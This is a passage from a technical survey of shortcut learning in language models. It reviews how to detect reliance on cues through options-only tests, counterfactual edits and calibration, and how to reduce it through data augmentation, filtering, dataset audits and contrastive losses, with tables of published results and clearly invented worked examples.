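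A high options-only score can come from real ability. Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models and found some trivial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements or tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, when the models guessed a question, it matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. A written trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, though these traces passed three standard checks.

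An investigator can test whether a trace describes a real shortcut by editing the options. In one question, the options for what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not from a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

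*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, flags a question if at least two of three models can answer it from the options alone, regardless of whether they used a trivial cue or real knowledge.

#### Ruling out other causes

Even a score above chance may have nothing to do with what the options say. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested models on questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges, after removing questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. But it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct more often than any other option. If a model picks position $j$ with frequency $q_j$ and the correct answer is there with frequency $g_j$, habit alone earns

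$$\sum_j q_j g_j .$$

For Llama, this is 28.7%, nearly its whole score.

A stricter check is to put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores the content picks each position with a fixed probability. These probabilities add up to 1, so its accuracy averaged over the four positions must be 25%, however strongly it prefers one of them. On 400 questions, GPT-5.6 averaged 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 36% and Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27%, which is within the range of chance. Sonnet strongly preferred the last position, but its average was above 25%, so it must also have used the content of the options.

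Ovcharov also tested some other explanations. GPT-5.6's score stayed between 46.3% and 52.4% when he reworded the instructions five ways. To test for memorised exam questions, he hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so some of the exam may have been in its training data. It was no more likely to answer those questions from the options than the others, although the sample was too small to exclude a modest effect.

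Legal knowledge remains a plausible explanation. One question asks what children under 14 may do independently, and its options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first uses the wording of Ukraine's Civil Code. A model that recognises the phrase can answer without using the question, but recognising it still takes some legal knowledge.

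#### Taking the options away

The reverse test keeps the question and hides the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. Let $A_{FT}$ be a model's accuracy when it writes its own answer and $A_{MC}$ its accuracy when it sees $k$ options. A model that guesses whenever it can't work out the answer should score $A_{FT}+(1-A_{FT})/k$ with options. Their measure of exploitation is the amount by which it does better:

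$$E=A_{MC}-\left(A_{FT}+\frac{1-A_{FT}}{k}\right).$$

For example, a model that answers 60% of questions without options should get 70% with four options. If it gets 82%, $E$ is 12 points.

Raman and colleagues found that large models tended to gain significantly when they could reason after seeing the options. When models had to finish reasoning before seeing them, multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they wrote their own answers. The advantage from seeing the options shrank when the researchers made "none of the above" the correct answer in one of every $k$ questions, which penalises picking the least implausible option. But a positive $E$ can also come from sensible use of the options, such as detecting an arithmetic mistake because the result isn't among them.

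Answer options can also lower a model's accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that removing them substantially improved reasoning models on HiToM, a test of what characters believe about one another's beliefs. With reasoning turned off, removing the options lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the failures the paper examined, reasoning models often tried to justify an option instead of working through the story.

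### Comparing questions with and without the cue

The simplest way to test whether a full-input model relies on a suspected cue is to score it separately on questions where the cue helps and questions where it doesn't. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) used this test in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* on RoBERTa-large models fine-tuned to fill in a blank in a prompt. Prompt-based fine-tuning needs few training examples, so researchers had expected the models to pick up fewer cues. The two tasks were natural language inference, with just 16 training examples per label, and COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event.

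| Training data | Type of cue | Accuracy with the cue | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Overlap between sentences (HANS) | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| SNLI | Overlap between sentences (HANS) | 91.3% | 31.7% |
| SNLI | Hypothesis alone | 82.2% | 67.1% |
| COPA, 100 examples | Question and options together | 87.9% | 54.2% |
| COPA, 100 examples | Options alone | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| COPA, 32 examples | Options alone | 77.7% | 76.8% |

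The HANS results are the most convincing because templates determine which pairs contain a misleading overlap, and the MNLI model scored far below the 50% that guessing would give. For the other rows, researchers sorted the questions by whether RoBERTa models could solve them from incomplete or scrambled input. The questions classed as having no cue are therefore ones that similar models had already failed, so they may just be harder.

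One of the sorting scores also looks wrong. Kavumba and colleagues report that RoBERTa reached 90.1% on MNLI from hypotheses alone, while earlier work with a simpler model found 53.9%. On SNLI, the same change of model added only 4.9 points. Until someone reproduces the MNLI figure, it is safer not to rely on the comparison that used it.

Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words within the HANS sentences, which destroys the meaning but leaves the overlap. The MNLI model's accuracy fell from 9.3% to 6.8% on pairs where plain word overlap misleads and from 99.0% to 92.3% on pairs where it helps, so the model made little use of word order. They draw the same conclusion about the SNLI model, but its accuracy on the misleading pairs fell from 57.0% to 16.7%, so it must have used word order on those pairs.

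### Adding a cue and counting changed answers

Adding a cue to existing questions avoids having to compare different questions. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added statements such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of MNLI pairs. These statements are always true, so they add the negation cue without changing the correct label.

Without worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 85.6% on the ordinary pairs to 54.3% on the pairs with negation, and Gemini-Pro's dropped from 76.2% to 53.1%. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored about the same on both, at 54.3% and 54.6%. When GPT-4 saw examples and reasoned step by step, the drop was smaller, from 83.0% to 67.3%. All of these models are now old.

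The strange sentences may have caused much of the drop. In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and red is red" five times to each pair, and GPT-4's accuracy fell to 67.4% although these phrases contain no negation. The two tests aren't exactly comparable, because the second adds more text and puts it in different places. A better control would compare two phrases of the same length in the same place, one with the cue and one without it. The investigator can then count how many answers change and how many of those move towards the answer the cue favours. If the added text merely disrupts the model, its answers should change in other directions too.

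Running this test on the same model before and after fine-tuning shows whether fine-tuning increased its reliance on the cue. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, compared five models before and after fine-tuning on eight text-classification tasks. Some models relied less on keywords after fine-tuning, especially when judging whether sentences were grammatical. But a model that can't yet do a task may base its guesses on almost any word, so a decrease from that starting point is hard to interpret.

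### Why good calibration doesn't rule out a shortcut

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

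A model can have an ECE of zero and still use nothing but a shortcut. The invented model that follows one cue word is 90% confident and 90% accurate on new questions from the same source, so it is perfectly calibrated there. On the edited questions, it is still 90% confident but only 10% accurate, so its ECE is 0.8. Calibration on the ordinary test shows only that the model has learned how often its cue works there.

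Bihani and Rayz found something similar in real models. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, yet at least 92% of their predictions relied on keywords. When the task was detecting hateful tweets, a similar share of predictions relied on keywords, but ECE was between 0.36 and 0.48. The keywords predicted the right answer much more reliably for news than for tweets.

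The percentages probably overstate the use of shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz count a prediction as a shortcut if one of the three words that influenced it most is strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. A positive prediction influenced by the word "awesome" would count, even though the word is good evidence that a review is positive. They also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their results are mixed. On a question-classification task, BERT had both the highest keyword reliance of the five models (97.4%) and by far the worst calibration (0.39).

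### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer fine-tunes a model on two-option questions and suspects that it has learned to choose the longer option. The test has 200 pairs, each with an original question and an edited version. The edited version keeps the same two options but changes which one is correct. The longer option is correct in 150 of the originals and therefore in 50 of the edited questions.

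| | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 178 of 200 | 89% |
| Edited questions | 130 of 200 | 65% |
| Whole pairs | 116 of 200 | 58% |

Accuracy is 31 points lower on the pairs than on the originals. The independence baseline is $0.89\times0.65$, or 58%, the same as the group score. This comparison gives no sign of a shortcut, and the edited questions may just be harder.

The developer next trains a copy of the model on the options alone. It gets 74% of the originals right, so the options do contain a cue. To find out whether the full model uses length, the developer separates the pairs by which version the longer option favours:

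| The longer option is correct in | Pairs | Originals correct | Edited questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 150 | 144 (96%) | 87 (58%) |
| The edited question | 50 | 34 (68%) | 43 (86%) |

The model does better on the edited questions when the longer option is correct there. If the edited questions were harder, or the model had memorised the originals, it should do worse on the edited questions in both rows. The failures also correlate with option length. In 76 pairs, the model gets exactly one question right, so it chose the same option both times, the longer one in 71 pairs and the shorter one in 5.

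The developer then adds a few neutral words to the shorter option of every question to make it the longer one. The model changes 130 of its 400 answers, 124 of them to the option that is now longer. When the developer adds the same number of words to both options, only 14 answers change, half in each direction. The extra words alone therefore can't explain the first result.

Finally, the developer tests the model as it was before fine-tuning. It gets 70% of the questions right when the longer option is correct and 66% when the longer option is wrong. After fine-tuning, the figures are 93.5% and 60.5%, so fine-tuning greatly increased the model's reliance on length.

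A length shortcut causes most of the gap. The 31-point gap corresponds to 62 pairs in which the model gets the original question right and the edited one wrong. In 58 of those pairs, it chose the longer option both times, so the shortcut could account for up to 29 points. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of the 58 errors may be ordinary mistakes that happened to favour the longer option.

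## Changing the training data

Developers can weaken a shortcut by changing the training data so that its cue no longer predicts the answer. This works well for cues they know about. But the benefit often doesn't extend to types of questions missing from the new data, which can also introduce new cues. A model can therefore score much higher at the group level on familiar types of variants while still relying on a shortcut.

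In the invented test for a length shortcut, each edit reverses the answer but keeps the same two options, so the longer option is correct in exactly half of the questions. A model trained on pairs like these would do no better than chance by choosing the longer option.

### Pairs with opposite answers

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write counterfactual pairs for training. For film reviews, workers had to reverse the reviewer's opinion, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst ever" to "wildest ever" in the description of a scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision and rejected about 2%.

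For natural language inference, workers rewrote one sentence of a pair to produce each of the other two labels, leaving the other sentence unchanged. Three different workers then checked each new pair. Workers took about five minutes to revise a review and about four to revise a sentence, and the project cost $10,778.

In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words when they reversed an opinion, so each word now appears in both a positive and a negative version of the same review. This removes the cue without anyone having to identify it.

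This table compares training on pairs with training on the same number of ordinary reviews. The SVM is a simple classifier that weighs individual words. The last column gives the range of group-level accuracy possible given the two item scores.

| Model | Training reviews | Original | Revised | Possible group-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 39.4–54.3% |
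| SVM | 1,700 pairs | 83.7% | 87.3% | 71.0–83.7% |
| BERT | 3,400 originals | 90.2% | 86.1% | 76.3–86.1% |
| BERT | 1,700 pairs | 88.5% | 95.1% | 83.6–88.5% |

The SVM's group-level accuracy must have risen by at least 16 points. BERT's possible ranges before and after the change in training data overlap, so its group-level accuracy may not have improved. BERT already classified most revised reviews correctly without training on any, probably because its pretraining had covered much more varied text.

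The same workers, following the same instructions, revised both the training and test reviews, so a model could do well on the revised test reviews by learning the workers' habits. Results on text from other sources are better evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

For the inference task, Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a model could still guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The model scored 69% when trained on the full SNLI dataset of 500,000 pairs, but 44% when trained on a mixture of 8,300 original and revised pairs. It scored 60% when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, so the revisions account for about 16 points of the 25-point drop and the smaller dataset accounts for the rest.

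The cue became weaker because each original hypothesis now appeared with three premises, each giving a different label. When the mixture replaced the same number of ordinary pairs, BERT, which saw both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% accuracy on pairs with a revised premise. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

### Features that the edits leave out

An edit also teaches the model that the unchanged words are irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of two children eating pizza. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes a true description false. If the training pairs change only verbs, the number stays the same whichever label is correct, so the model can learn to ignore numbers.

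Joshi and He analyse this with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. The robust features, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, have mean $y\mu_r$. The spurious features have mean $y\mu_s$ in the training data but are unrelated to the label in the test data. All features have noise of variance 1, and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ are unit vectors.

Fitting the model to ordinary data by least squares gives the weights $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$, so the model relies equally on the robust and spurious features. The best weights that ignore the spurious features are $\mu_r/2$ and 0. Training produces these weights if each edit moves all the robust features to the other label's average, because every spurious value then occurs equally often with both labels.

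Now suppose the edits change only some of the robust features, which make up a share $a$ of the squared length of $\mu_r$. The other robust features also occur equally often with both labels, so the model gives them zero weight. On the test data, the average squared difference from the best model's output is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}\ \text{with partial edits, and}\ \frac16\ \text{with no edits.}$$

Partial edits are therefore worse than none when $a$ is below one half. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their stated assumptions lead to one half. If the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error with no edits.

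They then tested this on real edits by grouping the revised SNLI pairs by what the workers had changed. Each RoBERTa model in the table was trained on 1,400 examples, either ordinary pairs or original pairs together with one kind of edit. The columns show accuracy on different kinds of edit.

| Trained on | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
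|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation edits by 14. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, lowered accuracy on other kinds of edits by less, but it didn't raise accuracy on phrase replacements.

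Results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Training with word replacements improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit that Joshi and He tested, including a rise from 61.0% to 70.8% on examples with changed numbers. Training on edits can therefore help with features that the edits don't change.

Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI, which has no such edits, rose as the set included more kinds of edit. But even the full variety of edits did not clearly beat ordinary data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on the revised data and 73.8% after training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. BERT's two scores were almost equal.

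*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) also found that training on edited examples had no advantage over training on a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on challenging examples. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits as general training data. Edits may still be worthwhile when an expert uses them to target a particular cue.

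Edits can even strengthen an existing cue. Workers often add a negation to create a contradiction, so hypotheses with "no" or "not" were contradictions more often in the revised data than in the originals. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation but isn't a contradiction. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the revised data.

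### Removing predictable questions

Filtering leaves the questions as they are and discards the ones that give too much away. AFLite, the algorithm used to filter Winogrande, works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model converts each question into a vector.
2. Many linear classifiers each train on a different random part of the dataset and predict the answers to the rest.
3. Each question receives a predictability score, which is the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that did not train on it.
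4. The algorithm removes a limited number of the most predictable questions and starts again from the second step. It stops when few predictable questions remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The limit in the fourth step keeps the algorithm from removing too many questions at once. In the invented training set of 1,000 questions, the cue word marks the correct option in 900. Removing all 900 at once would leave only the 100 counterexamples, from which a model could learn to avoid the option with the cue word. Removing them in small batches lets the algorithm stop when 100 of each kind remain and the cue no longer predicts the correct option, though by then it has discarded 80% of the data.

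A linear classifier may answer a question correctly by using ordinary knowledge rather than an accidental cue, and AFLite doesn't distinguish between the two. It also misses any cue that a larger model can use but the linear classifiers can't.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a simpler filter. They trained a small model for a while, then removed the examples it predicted with more than 90% confidence. Each of their three artificial tasks had a known shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5.

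Filtering raised average accuracy across the three tasks from 19.4% to 54.6% on questions where the shortcut is wrong. On arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 3.2% to 26.6%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model trained on filtered data still mostly followed the shortcut. The test was also unusual because 70% of the training labels followed the shortcut, apparently even where it was wrong, so the filter may have helped partly by removing incorrect labels.

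### How much to balance

*Competency Problems* (2021) sets a strict standard for training data. It assumes that in a language understanding task, no single feature should carry information about the answer. If $x_i$ is a feature, such as the presence of a word, then every label $y$ should be equally likely given that feature:

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\frac{1}{\text{number of labels}} .$$

By this standard, any link between a single word and the label is an artifact, so half of all film reviews that contain "awesome" should be negative. The argument is that a word's effect depends on its context, as in "not awesome" or "it could have been awesome", so a model that understands the task should need that context.

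Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlation is a poor guide to which features are harmful. A feature can correlate with the label even when changing it would leave the label unchanged, as "horror" does in film reviews. Conversely, if half the reviews containing "not" say "not good" and the other half say "not bad", the word has no correlation with the label, yet deleting it would reverse the opinion every time. Because nearly every feature correlates with the label to some degree, Eisenstein concludes that people must use their knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are harmful.

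Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that even if every word were balanced, a model could still use combinations of words, such as the paired code words in Feng and colleagues' experiment. Balancing every word would also remove useful correlations that reflect common sense and knowledge of the world. For example, people usually mean "awesome" as praise, but a model could not learn this from reviews in which the word was negative half the time.

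This objection barely applies to balancing the length of answer options, because length is not evidence that an answer is true. Balancing only features that are clearly irrelevant to the task, such as length, makes more sense than balancing everything. Even that can take substantial resources, as Zhang and colleagues found when they balanced the number of rules in their logic puzzles.

### Riddles and jokes for BRAINTEASER

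Developers can also add other data that require the same skill, instead of removing a cue. Ghashami and Mishra (2024) did this for their SemEval competition entry, AmazUtah_NLP, described in *Augmenting Lateral Thinking in Language Models with Humor and Riddle Data*. They reasoned that jokes and riddles, like the puzzles in BRAINTEASER, depend on an unexpected reading of familiar words.

They asked GPT-4 to write 211 multiple-choice questions in the style of jokes and took 4,531 riddles from the RiddleSense dataset. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base on these together with the competition's sentence and word puzzles. These are the results for sentence puzzles:

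| Training data | Original | Reworded | New scene | Group | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition puzzles | 90.0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| With jokes and riddles added | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

With the added data, the model solved 35 of the 40 groups, up from 33, but a gain of two groups is too small to show that the data helped. The model solved one more original, two more rewordings and two more new scenes, whereas CAR's gains on word puzzles were confined to the originals.

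Ghashami and Mishra suggest that the drop from 92.5% on the original puzzles to 87.5% on groups may come from the model's reliance on surface patterns that fail in the variants. The drop amounts to two puzzles. The group score is well above the 79.1% expected if results on the different versions were independent, and it is close to the maximum possible score of 90%, which was the model's accuracy on the new scenes.

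In their ablation, which adds one change at a time, the new data raises overall accuracy by 4.2 points and replacing BERT with DeBERTa raises it by 28.3. The jokes and riddles are added together, so the ablation can't show which helped. The BERT figure also needs checking, because the model's three item scores average 63.3%, but the ablation gives 60.0%.

For word puzzles, adding RiddleSense did not improve validation scores, and the final system trained only on word puzzles and jokes. Ghashami and Mishra think the riddles did not help because they depend on meaning, while word puzzles often depend on spelling. Jiang and colleagues found that, across all the teams, humour data tended to help with both kinds of puzzle, especially in fine-tuned systems.

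### Many versions of one template

A model trained on one template with many different numbers can't succeed by memorising a single answer. But it can still memorise a formula, such as $8a^2$ in the VAR-MATH area problem, because the formula gives the right answer for every training example.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues varied the names of the moves in Sokoban, which removed one specific shortcut but didn't help with larger puzzles. The same year, Brown and colleagues trained a model on template questions about videos, and its score rose almost as much without the videos as with them. More examples from the same templates would not have removed the regularities the model had learned.

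### Checking the data before training

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In a typical test question, a character leaves a room before someone else moves an object, and the model must say where that character thinks the object is. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), Zhong, Lai and colleagues searched eight theory-of-mind datasets for shortcuts before choosing which ones to train on.

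The researchers gave a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it to propose simple rules that might produce the answers. They wrote each rule as a program and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points above both random guessing and always giving the most common answer, and the difference was statistically significant. They also separately measured how well surface features, such as the length of an option, predicted the correct option.

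They classed four of the eight datasets as prone to shortcuts: ExploreToM, FANToM, ToMi and Hi-ToM. Hi-ToM asks nested questions, such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A rule based only on when the first of these characters leaves the scene is right 95% of the time. ExploreToM uses stories generated with the help of a program. Choosing the only room a story mentions or, for questions about containers, the last container gives 87% accuracy.

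However, a simple rule that scores well is not always a shortcut. One of the rules for ToMi answers "Where is the apple really?" with the last container in the story. This rule is correct because the question asks where the apple is, not what anyone believes. The audit can therefore reject questions that are merely easy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it can also miss cues that the language model doesn't identify.

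They trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM with SFT and with two kinds of reinforcement learning (RL), one of which had the model write out its reasoning. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training on ExploreToM | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| SFT on answers | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| RL without written reasoning | 96.1% | 34.0% |
| RL with written reasoning | 94.3% | 35.3% |

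All three methods raised scores on ExploreToM by more than 30 points but lowered scores on Hi-ToM by more than 8, so the training did not teach a general skill. However, Hi-ToM also has a strong shortcut, so the size of the drop does not reliably measure how much reasoning ability the models lost.

The written reasoning is more direct evidence. Language models acting as judges rated its logical consistency at 4.5 out of 10 before RL on ExploreToM and 1.0 afterwards, while its faithfulness to the story rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues explain that a model with a shortcut can reach an answer in a few words and doesn't have to invent facts. The low consistency score may therefore reflect missing steps more than contradictory ones.

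Training worked better on datasets that passed the audit. With RL and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1% on OpenToM, which asks questions about stories, and from 67.5% to 90.0% on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Ratings for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM and from 5.4 to 8.8 on ToMATO. Some of the improvement carried over between datasets. After RL on OpenToM, the model scored 70.4% on ToMATO, compared with 67.5% before training and 56.8% after SFT.

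Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5 reverse the answers by making small changes to the test stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". The last column again gives the range consistent with the two scores, assuming they cover the same questions.

| Dataset | Training | Original | Rewritten | Possible group-level accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | SFT on answers | 83.1% | 66.0% | 49.1–66.0% |
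| OpenToM | RL with written reasoning | 89.1% | 81.2% | 70.4–81.2% |
| ToMATO | SFT on answers | 87.9% | 73.8% | 61.7–73.8% |
| ToMATO | RL with written reasoning | 90.0% | 85.3% | 75.3–85.3% |

On both datasets, the lowest possible group score after RL is higher than the highest possible one after SFT. This is strong evidence that the RL-trained models respond better to changes in the story. It doesn't show that RL alone is responsible, because the SFT models learned only to give answers. On OpenToM, RL without written reasoning scored 78.7%, below SFT. A comparison with SFT on worked reasoning would show how much RL contributes.

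The SFT model's 17-point drop on OpenToM also suggests that a dataset can pass the audit and still contain shortcuts. The model may have found a cue that the audit missed, although ambiguity in some of the rewritten stories may also have contributed to the drop. The study does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because ExploreToM and OpenToM differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to remove the shortcuts from ExploreToM and retrain on it.

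### Variants to keep out of training

Training on the same kinds of variants that the test uses can raise group-level accuracy by replacing one shortcut with another. Suppose a model labels every statement about a picture "true". A developer adds training pairs, each containing a true statement and a false version that annotators made by inserting "not". The model learns to answer "false" when a statement contains "not" and "true" otherwise.

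| Test pairs | Before the new training | After the new training |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, and the same statement with "not" inserted | 0% | 100% |
| True statement, and the same statement with a number changed | 0% | 0% |

The first row looks like a complete success, even if every test picture is new. The second row reveals the problem because the answer changes while the new cue (the absence of "not") stays the same. True statements that contain "not" would reveal it too.

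A useful held-out variant therefore changes the answer in a way that no training example does, and leaves in place whatever cue the training examples may have taught. What this means in practice depends on the training data:

| Training data | Shortcut that could remain | Held-out variant that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that insert words | Ignoring the words already there | Changed numbers or verbs |
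| All three versions of BRAINTEASER puzzles | Always choosing the inventive answer | A similar story with the trick removed |
| The area problem with many values of $a$ | The memorised formula $8a^2$ | The same problem with $a/2$ on the right-hand side, where the area is $2a^2$ |
| Generated stories about moved objects | Choosing the last container | A character who leaves before the last move |

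The training and test sets in the BRAINTEASER competition contain the same three kinds of variant and probably most of the same tricks, so a fine-tuned system can achieve high group-level accuracy even if it can't handle a new trick or a question with no trick.

For this test, developers can train several copies of the model, leave a different kind of variant out each time, and score each copy on the kind it has not seen. They can then train the final model on every kind, but they need a new kind to test that model for remaining shortcuts.

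## Changing the training loss or the reward

Developers can also leave the training data unchanged and change how training scores the model's answers, so that it penalizes relying on a cue more heavily. The clearest success comes from reinforcement learning, where a stricter checker kept a model from learning to list answers when the task was to state a rule. Losses that compare related questions have had mixed results. Methods that only train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question can leave a shortcut in place or even strengthen it.

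### Comparing the questions in a pair

Ordinary fine-tuning calculates the loss for each question separately. Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, add a term that compares related questions, which they find in existing data or generate with simple rules. Johnson and Marasović give an example of such a pair. One question is whether Marsilea or Brabejum is the plant genus with more species, and the other is which has less. The answers are Marsilea and Brabejum. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the questions and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their answers, the ordinary loss for the pair is

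$$-\ln p(a_1\mid q_1)-\ln p(a_2\mid q_2).$$

The additional term is called contrastive estimation. One version measures how well the model matches each answer to its question:

$$-\ln\frac{p(a_1\mid q_1)}{p(a_1\mid q_1)+p(a_1\mid q_2)}-\ln\frac{p(a_2\mid q_2)}{p(a_2\mid q_1)+p(a_2\mid q_2)} .$$

Suppose a model ignores the words "more" and "less", and for both questions gives Marsilea a probability of 80% and Brabejum 20%. Its ordinary loss is 1.83. It can lower this to 1.39 by giving each answer 50%, while still ignoring the changed word. The contrastive term is 1.39 in both cases, because each fraction is one half whatever the two probabilities are. The model can lower the contrastive term only by responding to the changed word.

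However, a low contrastive term doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model could give Marsilea 100 times as much probability for the first question as for the second, and still give some third answer more probability than Marsilea or the other answer. Dua and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary loss as well.

They tested the method on pairs from ROPES with the language model T5. The table also includes unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of wrong answers. Johnson and Marasović give the first two columns of figures, and the other two can be calculated from those if each of the 844 groups is a pair.

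| Loss | Accuracy over all items | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.7% | 52.1% | 27.2% | 20.7% |
| With unlikelihood training | 68.3% | 55.6% | 25.4% | 19.0% |
| With contrastive estimation | 76.6% | 64.7% | 23.8% | 11.5% |

Contrastive estimation raised T5's group-level accuracy on ROPES by 12.6 points. But a model that ignores the edit between two paired questions gets exactly one of them right, and the share of pairs with that result fell by only 3.4 points. The share with both questions wrong fell by 9.2 points, and in some of those pairs the model may have noticed the edit but swapped the two answers. The gap between accuracy over all items and group-level accuracy narrowed only from 13.6 to 11.9 points. These figures are weak evidence that the loss removed a shortcut. Relative consistency can't show whether it did, because it was already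 100% with the ordinary loss.

Johnson and Marasović then tried contrastive estimation on CondaQA, the set of reading questions about negation, with two sizes of UnifiedQA-v2. The percentages they report are consistent with a test set of 196 groups, so the table converts them to the number of groups solved.

| Model | Loss | Accuracy over all items | All four versions | Original and rewording | Original and changed scope | Original and negation removed |
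|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Ordinary | 67.2% | 53 | 114 | 84 | 83 |
| Large | Contrastive only | 67.4% | 56 | 120 | 79 | 85 |
| Large | Both, equal weight | 67.7% | 56 | 125 | 84 | 87 |
| Large | Both, ordinary at one third | 68.2% | 59 | 124 | 85 | 88 |
| 3B | Ordinary | 75.6% | 87 | 140 | 110 | 119 |
| 3B | Contrastive only | 75.4% | 86 | 138 | 110 | 121 |
| 3B | Both, equal weight | 75.5% | 88 | 139 | 110 | 119 |
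| 3B | Both, ordinary at one third | 76.5% | 90 | 144 | 115 | 125 |

With the best setting, the large model solved six more complete groups than with the ordinary loss, and the 3B model, which is bigger despite the names, solved three more. Gains this small could easily be chance, especially for the best of three settings. By comparison, the 3B model solved 34 more groups than the large model with the same loss. With equal weights, the large model solved 11 more pairs with a rewording but no more pairs with a changed scope, although a loss that contrasts questions should help most when the answer changes.

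CondaQA may offer fewer shortcuts to remove. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), models can't solve it from the question, the type of edit or the negation word alone. Its passages also contain more than 200 different expressions of negation, whereas earlier datasets mostly used "not" (*CONDAQA*, 2022). If the models' errors come from a poor grasp of negation, a loss that penalises shortcuts won't correct them. The partial-input tests could have missed a cue, though, so this explanation is uncertain.

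*Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) reports that a contrastive loss helped a document-retrieval system recognise relationships between similar questions. The developers also added training data, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement.

### Giving more weight to items where the cue misleads

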